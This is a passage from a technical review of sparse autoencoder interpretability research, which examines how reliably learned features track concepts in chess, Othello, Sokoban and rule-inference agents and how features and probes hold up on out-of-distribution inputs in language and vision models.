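The closest SAE study uses noughts and crosses. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play the game, then examined them with SAEs trained on general text. They projected the SAE reconstructions of all 5,478 board states onto a map and checked which properties organised it. Whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed had strong effects, but whether boards were rotations or reflections of each other had almost none, at any layer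 or stage of training.

This test covers all the features together, and a few symmetric ones could go unnoticed in a two-dimensional map. An SAE trained on general text might also lack features for this game. But the models' play also suggests that symmetry is missing. On related boards, the best-performing model chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time, whether or not training had included that group of boards, though a mismatch needn't be an error where several moves are equally good. So the network itself lacks at least some of the symmetry, and a better SAE would not have found all of it.

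A feature is more likely to keep firing when the colours are swapped, because OthelloGPT represents discs relative to the player to move. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, "my disc on d3" would still be true and its feature should still fire. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also describes the model's board representation as having separate components for the square and for whose disc is on it.

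Othello games rarely allow a test of whether a feature still fires when the colours are swapped. The swapped position has the same number of discs but the other player to move, and since each move adds one disc, that can happen only if a player has had to pass. The test is easier in chess because White can waste a move. After 1.e4 e5 it is White's turn. After 1.e3 e5 2.e4 the pawns are on the same squares but it is Black's turn, which is the same position with the colours swapped. The ChessGPT feature that responded to a knight on e7 or e2, depending on whose turn it was, suggests that some features would still fire after the swap.

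(The test would show little for the chess program Leela. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), its input already turns the board to face the player to move.)

### Is it the SAE or the network?

When a feature stops firing on an altered input, linear probes and interventions can help locate the failure. One probe is trained on ordinary games and another on altered games, and both are tested on altered games that neither has seen. Editing the activations along a probe's direction then shows whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

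| Ordinary probe | Probe trained on altered games | Effect of intervention | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| works | works | moves change | The feature misses information that the network still uses |
| fails | works | moves change | The network uses a different direction, and the SAE may have no feature for it |
| works or fails | works | none | The information is present, but the network may not use it here |
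| fails | fails | not applicable | The network probably lacks the information in linear form at this layer and token |

The ordinary probe for check can learn to read the plus sign, because every check in its training games has one. It would then fail for the same reason as the check features. The second probe needs training games with the sign removed, and ideally some with false signs, so that the sign no longer predicts check.

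If the second probe works, researchers can also run it on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. If it still detects check there, other features carry the information. If it detects check only in the original activations, the SAE has lost that information.

A probe can mislead if it isn't tested with an intervention. Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent choose legal moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible, to try to make the network play an illegal move. For their network trained on Lichess games to predict the next token, 81% of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded.

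They conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves. This may be too strong, because their probes read only the last layer. Earlier layers could have used the board to choose a move, and the board could still be decodable from the last layer afterwards. Nanda and colleagues did change OthelloGPT's moves by editing its internal representation of the board.

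The layer also affects whether an intervention works. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board into the network as it processed the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the edit and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same edit had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. So if an intervention at layer 6 of ChessGPT did nothing, the network could still be using the information elsewhere.

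In one case, *MetaOthello* uses probes and steering together to trace a failure at least partly to the network. Some long move sequences are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant that removes discs, but random games of the variant almost never produce them. On these sequences, the variant's probes at layer 5 were correct on only 67% of squares, while the probes for ordinary Othello were correct on 99%. When Chawla and colleagues steered the activations at layer 2 towards the variant, the same variant probes improved to 77%, so the low score was not entirely due to the probes reading the wrong directions.

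## What do features track in game agents that see the board?

ChessGPT and OthelloGPT have to infer the board from a list of moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, receives the board directly, so its features can't fail because a plus sign is missing from the game text. Leela also learns to win games rather than to continue game records, and its features can track threats and planned moves as well as piece positions. Researchers have found features of all these kinds in networks that receive the board, but they have rarely counted how many similar positions the features miss. In the one study that did so for chess tactics, most of the tactical features missed more than half of the similar positions.

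### What changes when the board is the input

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes Leela's input as a stack of 112 8×8 grids. Thirteen grids describe the current board, mostly by marking where each kind of piece stands. Another 91 do the same for the seven previous boards, and the last eight hold facts such as castling rights. The input separates the player's pieces from the opponent's, whichever colour is to move.

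In the network, each square has its own activation vector. The same SAE is applied to each of the 64 vectors, so every feature has 64 strengths per position. One feature for "my knight" can fire on whichever square has a knight, so the network doesn't need a separate feature for "knight on f3". Precision and recall are then calculated over squares instead of positions. If a player has two knights and the feature fires on only one, its recall on that board is 0.5.

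Move order can still matter to a network that sees the board if its input includes previous boards, because these usually differ between two games that reach the same position. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict human players' moves. A network predicted 55.4% of moves correctly with seven previous boards as input, and 54.0% with only the current board. The previous boards affect what such a network predicts, so a feature in it could respond differently to the same position when it is reached by different routes.

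### Comparing better and worse continuations

Poupart wanted features that represent Leela's plans, which a single position may not reveal. From a starting position, or root, he built one better and one worse continuation. The better one follows the moves that Leela's network ranks highest without searching ahead. For the worse one, he removed the top-ranked move and sampled from the rest.

He then joined the activation vector from the root to the vector from a position later in each continuation:

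$$h^+ = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^+)], \qquad h^- = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^-)]$$

Here $s_0$ is the root, and $s_t^+$ and $s_t^-$ are the positions $t$ moves into the better and worse continuations. Both joined vectors contain the same root, so any difference between them comes from the continuations.

A contrastive SAE splits its dictionary into c-features, for what the two vectors have in common, and d-features, for what distinguishes them. It adds a new term to the usual loss:

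$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on the better continuation and 3 on the worse one. It adds 1 to the loss if it is a c-feature and 6 if it is a d-feature. If its strengths are 0 and 3 instead, it adds 3 as a c-feature and nothing as a d-feature. So the loss pushes c-features towards equal strengths and d-features towards firing on only one of the two continuations. Another term makes the c-features reconstruct the root by themselves.

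The contrast term treats the two continuations alike, so it rewards any difference between them. A d-feature for "my knight" could satisfy the term at a square where only one continuation has a knight, even if the knight isn't why that continuation is better. Poupart also trained a linear probe to predict from the d-features which continuation was better.

As a sanity check, Poupart tested such probes on positions held out of training. The probe's F1 was 0.537 with c-features, 0.566 with d-features and 0.578 with both. (He writes that the c-features did better, but his table shows the reverse.) If better and worse continuations were equally common, random guessing would score 0.5 and always answering "better" would score 0.67. The d-features therefore contain little information that a linear probe can use to tell good plans from bad ones.

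Poupart also checked how often and where features fired. Among the c-features, 153 fired less than 0.1% of the time, while 119 d-features fired more than 10% of the time. Some features were tied to one square, such as a1. Others were tied to one continuation, and Poupart compares these to lookup tables. He shows one that was active on almost every square of one board and inactive on another. Such a feature clearly fails to generalise, because it has memorised a particular line of play instead of detecting something that similar positions share.

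The more promising features come from a hand-picked set. One seems to track piece safety, and is active on a king, a safe square for it and the path between them. Another seems to detect rook threats. On one board it is active on a square from which a black rook could give check, and on another it is active on a knight that a white rook could take. Poupart chose these boards from the 16 samples that activated each feature most.

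### What a list of top examples leaves out

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the positions that activate it most strongly. These examples can suggest a good label, but they can't show whether the feature fires on every position that fits the label. Measuring recall for rook threats, for example, requires counting the positions that contain a rook threat but don't activate the feature, and a list of the strongest activations leaves those out.

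Suppose 10,000 positions in a dataset contain a fork, and one feature fires on all of them while another fires on 200. The first has a recall of 1 and the second a recall of 0.02, but the top 16 examples for both could all be forks. Extending the list to the top 200 would still not distinguish them.

Top examples are also limited evidence of precision. Even if the 16 boards were a random sample of a feature's firings and all 16 were hits, its precision could still be as low as 83%, at 95% confidence. But the boards are the feature's strongest firings, and weaker firings are often less accurate, as with the Arabic feature described earlier.

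Tests that start from the property, such as coverage, find positions that have the property but where the feature doesn't activate, which are often informative. If a feature for knight checks mostly misses checks on squares that a pawn defends, its label should probably mention pawns.

### Forty features from a network that imitates humans

Monroe and colleagues studied an early version of Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but doesn't reconstruct the vector it reads. Instead, it reads the vector $x$ that enters an MLP and predicts the vector $y$ that comes out:

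$$z = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

The list $z$ contains the feature strengths, and $\sigma$ is a rule that keeps most of them at zero, such as TopK. Training makes $\hat{y}$ close to $y$. A transcoder feature therefore describes a step in the computation. Its encoder vector represents what the MLP responds to, and its decoder vector represents what the MLP adds in response.

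Monroe and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder that covers the network's fourth and fifth layers. They chose these layers because early investigations suggested they were the easiest to interpret. A feature that reads the fourth layer's input can help predict the MLP output of both layers, so the transcoder doesn't need to learn the same feature again for the fifth.

They looked at the squares that most strongly activated the first 20 features in each layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so this sample is much fairer than a hand-picked one. Their labels include an opposing knight pinned by a bishop, a square from which the player's knight could give check, and an opposing king in danger of mate on its back rank. Of the 38 features with a published annotation, they called six uninterpretable and one not fully interpretable.

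Some of the other labels are imprecise. One feature marks "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Two others in the same layer have nearly the same label, a square that pawns of both sides control. If both fired on every such square, one would be redundant and the sparsity penalty would favour dropping it. Each probably fires on only some of those squares, but the top examples don't show which.

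All of this evidence comes from top examples, which Monroe and colleagues took from the transcoder's own training data. Their sample shows that most features in these layers have recognisable top examples. They didn't count misses, so the features' recall is unknown, and they didn't change any features to see whether the predicted move changed.

### Counting hits and misses in Leela

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, one of Leela's transformer networks. Without search, BT4 finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Lin and colleagues used positions from Lichess to train a transcoder for the MLP in each of BT4's 15 layers.

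They also decomposed the attention modules, which move information between squares. Their tool, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, gives each feature its own pattern of squares to read from. The strength of a Lorsa feature at square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a single number read from square $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that square $i$ gives it. The separate terms $A_{ij} v_j$ show where the feature's strength came from. If a feature fires on h7 mainly because of a term from d3, and a bishop stands on d3, the feature may represent the bishop's control of h7.

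Three chess players rated the features' activations for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and single MLP neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of 21 features and measured how well the rule matched the squares where the feature fired. The table shows a selection, with F1 calculated from their figures.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
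| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% | 0.92 |
| The square where the predicted move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% | 0.88 |
| A square that an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% | 0.20 |
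| The target of an opposing queen's mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| A square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% | 0.16 |
| The square where the predicted move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

The features track piece placement very well, which isn't surprising because the input gives the placement directly. Features for tactics are much less complete. Five of the six in the full list have a recall below 40%. The sixth, for squares where the player's queen or rook could give check, reaches 75.2%.

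Lin and colleagues measured a feature for squares of the king's colour and found it active on fewer than one in eleven such squares. Their illustration of this kind of feature is misleading because it shows a board on which every square of the right colour is active.

They attribute the low recall to feature splitting or absorption, which makes the rules broader than what the features represent. For example, the "mate in one" feature might detect only mates along a diagonal. A narrower rule would then raise its recall. They also point out that their test is strict about precision. It treats any activation above 10% of a feature's maximum as firing, so weak activity on an irrelevant square counts as a mistake.

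The recall figures may be too high. Lin and colleagues based them on up to 1,000 activations per feature, taken from the training data rather than held-out games. If the sample included only positions where the feature fired somewhere, the counts would omit any misses in positions where it did not fire at all. The 21 features were also selected from roughly 490,000 across all the transcoders and Lorsa modules, so the table shows what some features can do but not what is typical.

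### Changing a feature to change the move

A feature can match a rule without affecting the network's move, so Lin and colleagues also intervened on features. Most of their interventions use one position, in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

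The mate works because a knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from defending h7. The feature for rook defence is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activity from g7 to h7, BT4 behaved as if the rook defended the pawn on h7. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off.

This is good evidence that the feature matters where it is active. But the feature is inactive on about three-quarters of the squares that fit its rule, and the intervention doesn't show how BT4 represents the rook's defence of those squares. Other features may represent it, or the network may not need the information there.

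In another test, Lin and colleagues compared ablating a feature with changing the board itself. Removing White's own pawn from g2 raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but ablating the "my pawn" feature on g2 raised it to 90.6%. We would expect such similar effects on this move if the network uses the feature to represent the pawn. The feature's 100% precision and recall also support the "my pawn" label in this case.

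Their explanation of why the pawn matters is less well supported. They argue that the pawn makes BT4 overestimate how well defended its position is, partly through a feature for queen exchanges. But strongly suppressing that feature raised the mating move's probability by only 3.62%, so the feature explains little of the jump to 90.6%.

Three Lorsa features carry information about the bishop on d3. Blocking their connection from d3 to h7 lowered the mating move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this does more than remove the features and may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Lin and colleagues suggest that similar features in different layers compensate for one another. The three features' decoder vectors do point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with a random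 baseline of 0.17.

### When single channels do as well as features

An SAE is useful if it finds something that the network's neurons don't already show, but SAEs trained on a Sokoban agent mostly didn't. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily make a level impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a small convolutional network that keeps a memory from one move to the next. In each of the network's three layers, the part of the memory given to the SAEs has 32 channels. Each channel holds one number per square and works like one neuron repeated across the board.

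Taufeeque and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on these 32 numbers and kept the ones that reconstructed well and had features they could interpret. They then compared features with single channels by counting both hits and misses against the true state or the agent's next move. These are the results for the last layer:

| What is detected | Channel precision | Channel recall | SAE precision | SAE recall |
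| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A target square | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| A target or box not yet solved | 94.9% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 86.6% |
| The agent will move down | 98.4% | 80.8% | 98.0% | 79.1% |
| The agent will move left | 85.5% | 84.6% | 96.1% | 63.2% |
| The agent will move right | 97.0% | 86.9% | 94.6% | 78.5% |

Across the four directions, the SAE features' F1 scores averaged 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels'. The feature for moving left would look better than its channel in a list of examples, because a higher share of its firings are correct. But it misses more than a third of the moves to the left, while the channel misses about 15%.

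This is likely because these facts are hardly in superposition. If the network already has a channel just for "move left", an SAE has nothing to separate and can only split the signal or lose some of it. Another channel is positive for unsolved squares and negative for solved ones. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so the SAE needed two features to represent what that one channel does.

Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes to find a longer plan in this network. Their best probe predicts the direction in which a box will leave each square, and it correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations along the probe's directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49% of cases. None of the SAE features they list represents this plan, but the comparison is unequal because the probe used 192 numbers per square from all three layers, while each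 SAE used 32 from one layer.

### Covering decisions in a game with hidden rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent has to work out which of four buckets each coloured shape belongs in. The game accepts or rejects each move, and the agent has to infer the rule from these responses. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two such rules. Under one, circles go into bucket 0, and under the other they go into bucket 1. The two rules never put a shape in the same bucket, so one response is enough to tell them apart. The trained agent usually tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move.

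Tan and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from the moments when the agent chooses an object and a bucket. They trained it both to reconstruct the activations and to help a linear layer predict the agent's choice. Features for the chosen shape or bucket therefore partly result from this second goal.

Their score resembles board reconstruction, the combined test that Karvonen and colleagues used for chess and Othello. For each concept, such as "the agent chose a circle", they selected every feature whose precision was at least $\tau$. Recall is the share of decisions with that concept on which at least one of the selected features fired. The results at $\tau = 0.8$, averaged over concepts and based on 10,000 held-out decisions, were:

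| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive given that the group of features is right only about half the times it fires. Each feature on its own is right at least 80% of the time, but their mistakes add up. If the agent chose each bucket equally often, each would account for 2,500 of the 10,000 decisions, and a group with these scores would fire on all 2,500 and on about 2,400 others. A detector that was always on would also have perfect recall, with a precision of 0.25.

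The recall figures could also be too high if Tan and colleagues selected the features on the same 10,000 decisions they used for scoring. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this risk by using separate games.

Tan and colleagues illustrate individual features with the 64 decisions that activate them most strongly. One feature is active when the agent starts a game by putting a circle into bucket 1, and these moves succeed about half the time. This is consistent with the agent testing a rule before it has any evidence. The feature could represent that strategy in general, or only some of the boards on which the agent uses it. To find out, Tan and colleagues could count how often the feature is active across all games that the agent opens with that move.

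## Do features keep working outside the training distribution?

In most published tests, SAE features become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Linear probes often do too, and which degrades more varies by test. The evidence from board games is limited. Apart from the check features that stopped firing when ChessGPT's input lacked a plus sign, the main result concerns illegal moves in Othello, and it measures all of an SAE's features together.

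### Illegal moves in Othello

Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT only on legal games, so a game with an illegal move is out of distribution for the network. *From States to Dynamics* tests whether the network's activations reveal such a move. It covers three kinds of illegal move:

- placing a disc on an occupied square
- placing a disc on an empty square where it traps no opposing discs
- making a move that would be legal only if it were the other player's turn

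The SAEs had probably not seen illegal moves either. Five of the eight SAEs compared came from Karvonen and colleagues, and the paper adds three, trained on 300 million tokens from the same source of games. The paper confirms that the separate games used for its probes contain no illegal moves, but it doesn't report checking the SAEs' training games.

Each test game starts as a legal game. One version replaces a single move with an illegal one, and a control version replaces the same move with a different legal one. Both keep all the later moves, but either replacement may make some of those moves illegal, so the comparison may be between two illegal games.

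The detector measures how far the activations travel between moves. If $z_t$ is the activation vector at move $t$, the step length is

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

Illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps than legal ones. A possible reason is that a legal move always flips at least one disc, which gives the network more squares to update, but the paper doesn't test this. Typical step lengths change during a game, so the detector subtracts the average for that move number in legal games, $\mu_t$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_t$. A minus sign makes short steps score high:

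$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The final score is the average of $g_t$ over the suspect move and the three after it, minus the average over the four moves before it, with the difference multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. The detector needs legal games for its averages but no examples of illegal moves.

The table gives AUROC scores for telling illegal moves from legal ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

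| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe trained on labelled illegal moves | 0.94 |
| Step length in the best SAE's code (Gated) | about 0.75 |
| Step length in the raw activations | 0.68 |
| Step length, one legal move against another | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The network clearly represents something about legality, since the probe finds it easily. On the raw activations, the detector was better at finding moves that trap nothing (0.76) than moves onto occupied squares (0.60). The SAE result of 0.75 is the highest of eight on the same 500 games, so it may be slightly too high, although several of the other SAEs also beat the raw activations.

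Neither version of the detector would reliably detect illegal moves. At its best cut-off, the detector on raw activations flags 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. If one move in a hundred were illegal, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The result also does not show whether any single feature keeps its meaning. Step length in an SAE's code adds up the changes in all 8,192 feature strengths regardless of what each feature represents, so randomly swapping the feature labels would leave every step length unchanged. A feature for "my disc on d3" could start firing on the wrong squares after an illegal move, and this might even help the detector.

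A test of single features would need a true board after the illegal move, and the rules of Othello don't define one. If the move traps no discs, researchers could add the new disc to the board and flip no others. They could then measure each feature's F1 on the other 63 squares and compare it with the F1 after a legal move.

### Features for questions that a model can't answer

Studies of language models more often test whether a feature chosen on one labelled dataset still works on another. The second dataset is out of distribution for the classifier built on the feature, but not necessarily for the network or the SAE.

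Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features of answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. With 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions about them, they searched for the features whose strength on the last token best predicted answerability. They fitted a scale and an offset for each of the best features, then tested them on four other datasets:

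- IDK, which has questions in the style of SQuAD
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a named person, who may or may not be a celebrity

On SQuAD itself, the best single features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. The probes had a trained weight for every entry of the activation vector, so their higher accuracy on in-distribution data isn't surprising.

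Neither method was reliably better on the other datasets. At layer 31, the probe and several features did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. At layer 20, the features chosen on SQuAD generally did worse, but a closer search of the same SAE found good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions.

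Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist but that the standard way of choosing them can miss them. This fits the layer 20 result, but those features may not represent answerability. For example, a feature for famous people would separate answerable from unanswerable celebrity questions very well but would be useless for equations. A single feature that worked on all five datasets would be much better evidence of a general concept.

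When Heindrich and colleagues chose features and trained probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, performance on other datasets could fall considerably. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can be unanswerable. A feature that detects mismatched passages would do well on BoolQ but would not be expected to respond to an undefined variable.

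Larger combinations of features were more accurate on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single feature, and sometimes worse. Agreement between training runs didn't guarantee transfer either. Linear probes trained on different samples pointed in very similar directions, but their performance on new datasets still varied widely.

None of this tests inputs that are unfamiliar to the SAE. Heindrich and colleagues mention a 2024 study of bioweapons classifiers by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues that comes closer. In that study, SAE features could work well in languages the classifier had not been trained on, but performance could drop when the training data of the network, the SAE and the classifier differed in format.

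### Do features make better classifiers under shift?

If each feature stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. For eight of the tasks, they also made or obtained test data that differed from the training data. Two of these test sets used harder grammar and logical entailment tests, three changed the language, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

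Their SAE classifier is a logistic regression on the features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative training examples. The baseline is a logistic regression on the raw activations. On 300 shifted examples per task, the SAE classifier often did worse than the baseline.

Heindrich and colleagues described an earlier version of this work as giving mixed results on other languages, similar to their own results. The 2025 paper's results are less favourable to SAEs.

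Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the SAE classifier's poor results. It might use features that are only accidentally related to the task, or relevant features that stop working when the data shifts. To test the first explanation, they took three tasks on which the classifier did badly and kept the eight features with the largest differences. One language model described the features, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant feature was for mentions of living rooms, and the least relevant was for materials used in scientific experiments.

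Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task, so irrelevant features had lowered performance somewhat. The result for the third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, is hard to interpret. The paper reports that pruning raised the AUROC by 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, so one of those statements must be wrong.

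These results are about classifiers, not individual features. The classifier could fail after the shift because of the weights it gives to the other seven features, even if the "living room" feature still fires on exactly the right sentences.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines known concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies data in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together during training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. It argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on such data when the network has more concepts than dimensions, so a probe outperforming an SAE is not a reason to abandon sparse codes.

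An invented example in two dimensions shows why. Suppose the three concepts have directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, their strengths are never negative, and we want to detect concept 1.

In training, activations with concepts 1 and 2 lie between 0 and 120 degrees, and those with concepts 2 and 3 lie between 120 and 240. A line through the origin at 120 degrees separates them perfectly. Everything from −60 to 120 degrees is on the side labelled "concept 1 present".

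In the test, activations with concepts 1 and 3 lie between 240 and 360 degrees. Concept 1 is present in all of them, but when concept 3 is stronger, the activation lies between 240 and 300 degrees, on the wrong side of the line. The probe misses concept 1 in all those cases, although it made no mistakes in training.

No other straight line would work, because concept 1 is present across 240 degrees of the plane and one side of a line covers only 180. A ReLU feature has the same limitation, since it also fires on one side of a straight boundary.

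Sparse coding avoids the problem by searching for the best code for each activation, instead of using an encoder to compute it in one step:

$$\min_{f \ge 0} \ \lVert x - W_d f \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

In this example, concepts 1 and 3 are the only pair that can produce an activation at 270 degrees. The paper reports that sparse coding recovered the true concepts, up to scale, where SAEs did not. Sparse coding takes more computation for each input and still depends on the right directions in $W_d$.

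The same problem could arise in a chess network when two pieces each appear often in the training games but are rarely on the board together. In positions with both pieces, a feature's recall for "knight on f3" could fall even if the network represents the knight exactly as usual.

### Images in new styles

The most favourable claim comes from research on vision models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on three image networks, using photographs from ImageNet. They fitted one linear classifier to each SAE's code and another to the network's original embedding, the activation vector that summarises an image. They then tested both classifiers on other collections of images from ImageNet classes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the SAE's code instead of the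 original embedding.

| Network | New photographs | Sketches | Photographs chosen to be hard | Art and cartoons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

In Olson and colleagues' table, the SAE helped in five of twelve comparisons, and average accuracy across the four collections fell for all three networks. They nevertheless conclude that SAE features improve generalisation out of distribution. DINOv2's gain on hard photographs is impressive, but its loss on art is more than twice as large.

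They also trained SAEs without a sparsity penalty, which gave results similar to those from the original embeddings. This suggests that at least some of the change comes from sparsity rather than from the larger number of features. They warn that more careful tuning might raise the baseline's scores.

### Rejecting the unfamiliar and covering the new

That test changes the style of the images but keeps the same classes. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also ask what happens when the class is new. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and measure how well that set matches the set of inputs on which a feature fires.

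A ReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, and that side extends indefinitely into regions where the SAE had no training data. A feature could therefore separate tench, a kind of fish, from every other class in its training data and still fire on many unfamiliar images.

Requiring several features to fire at once encloses a smaller region. In one experiment on familiar classes, the best single ReLU feature for tench had an F1 of 0.446, while requiring five features to fire together gave 0.768.

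A tight fit can take a great many features. Zhang and colleagues prove that $m$ features can enclose a smooth, rounded region in $r$ dimensions with an error of at most a constant times

$$m^{-2/(r-1)}$$

Halving this bound takes twice as many features in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 21 dimensions. The proof also assumes that the features can be chosen freely, whereas an SAE has only those it learned.

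Zhang and colleagues then left the tench class out of the data and tested the SAE's features on it. Combinations of features learned from other classes partly detected the missing one. The features also did not fire on most of the unfamiliar images they were supposed to reject, but settings that rejected more of these images could make familiar classes harder to detect. For example, a feature that never fires rejects every unfamiliar image but has a recall of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, continuing to detect known concepts and covering new ones.

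*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's SAE code with the average code for the class the network predicts, and treats a low cosine similarity as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. On a vision transformer, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924 for detecting unfamiliar kinds of images, compared with 0.894 for the best existing method. On a ResNet, its lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

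They also labelled each feature using the familiar images that activated it most, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of the strongest features fitted 600 test images. Labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, and the difference was larger in later layers. This is fairly direct evidence that features' labels become less accurate out of distribution, although the test covers only features that fired, not those that should have fired but didn't.

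The three vision studies don't contradict one another, because they set different tasks and use different baselines:

| Study | What the SAE has to do | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olson and colleagues | Sort images in new styles into known classes, using all features | The original embedding |
| Zhang and colleagues | Match a class, including one left out of the data, with one or a few features | Single features against combinations |
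| Karmacharya and colleagues | Tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, using the whole code | Other detection methods |

The detector works because unfamiliar images activate different patterns of features than familiar ones do. Some of those differences are errors for anyone who relies on a feature to mean the same thing everywhere, so success at detecting unfamiliar images can even be a bad sign for individual features.

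### How a feature can fail

**The network's representation changes.** A feature has a fixed encoder vector, so it can fail if the network represents the same fact in another direction. If the direction for "knight on f3" turned 60 degrees away from the encoder vector on unusual games, the feature's response to the knight would halve. The network may also lose the information altogether. ResNet's original embeddings were only 5% accurate on the hard photographs, so most of that failure came before the SAE.

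**The encoder's threshold no longer fits.** Suppose a feature fires when its encoder's response exceeds 2. On familiar positions with a knight on f3, the response averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the feature fires on about 98% of them. If every response were 30% weaker on unfamiliar positions, the average would be 2.1 and the feature would fire on only 61%, even though its direction is still right. Using some labelled unfamiliar positions to choose a lower threshold would restore the lost recall.

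A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest feature responses, so a feature can have a positive response and still be inactive. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. They found it in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words starting with S often had a positive response on the tokens it missed. On an unfamiliar input, other features could respond more strongly and push a feature out of the top $k$ even though its own response hasn't changed.

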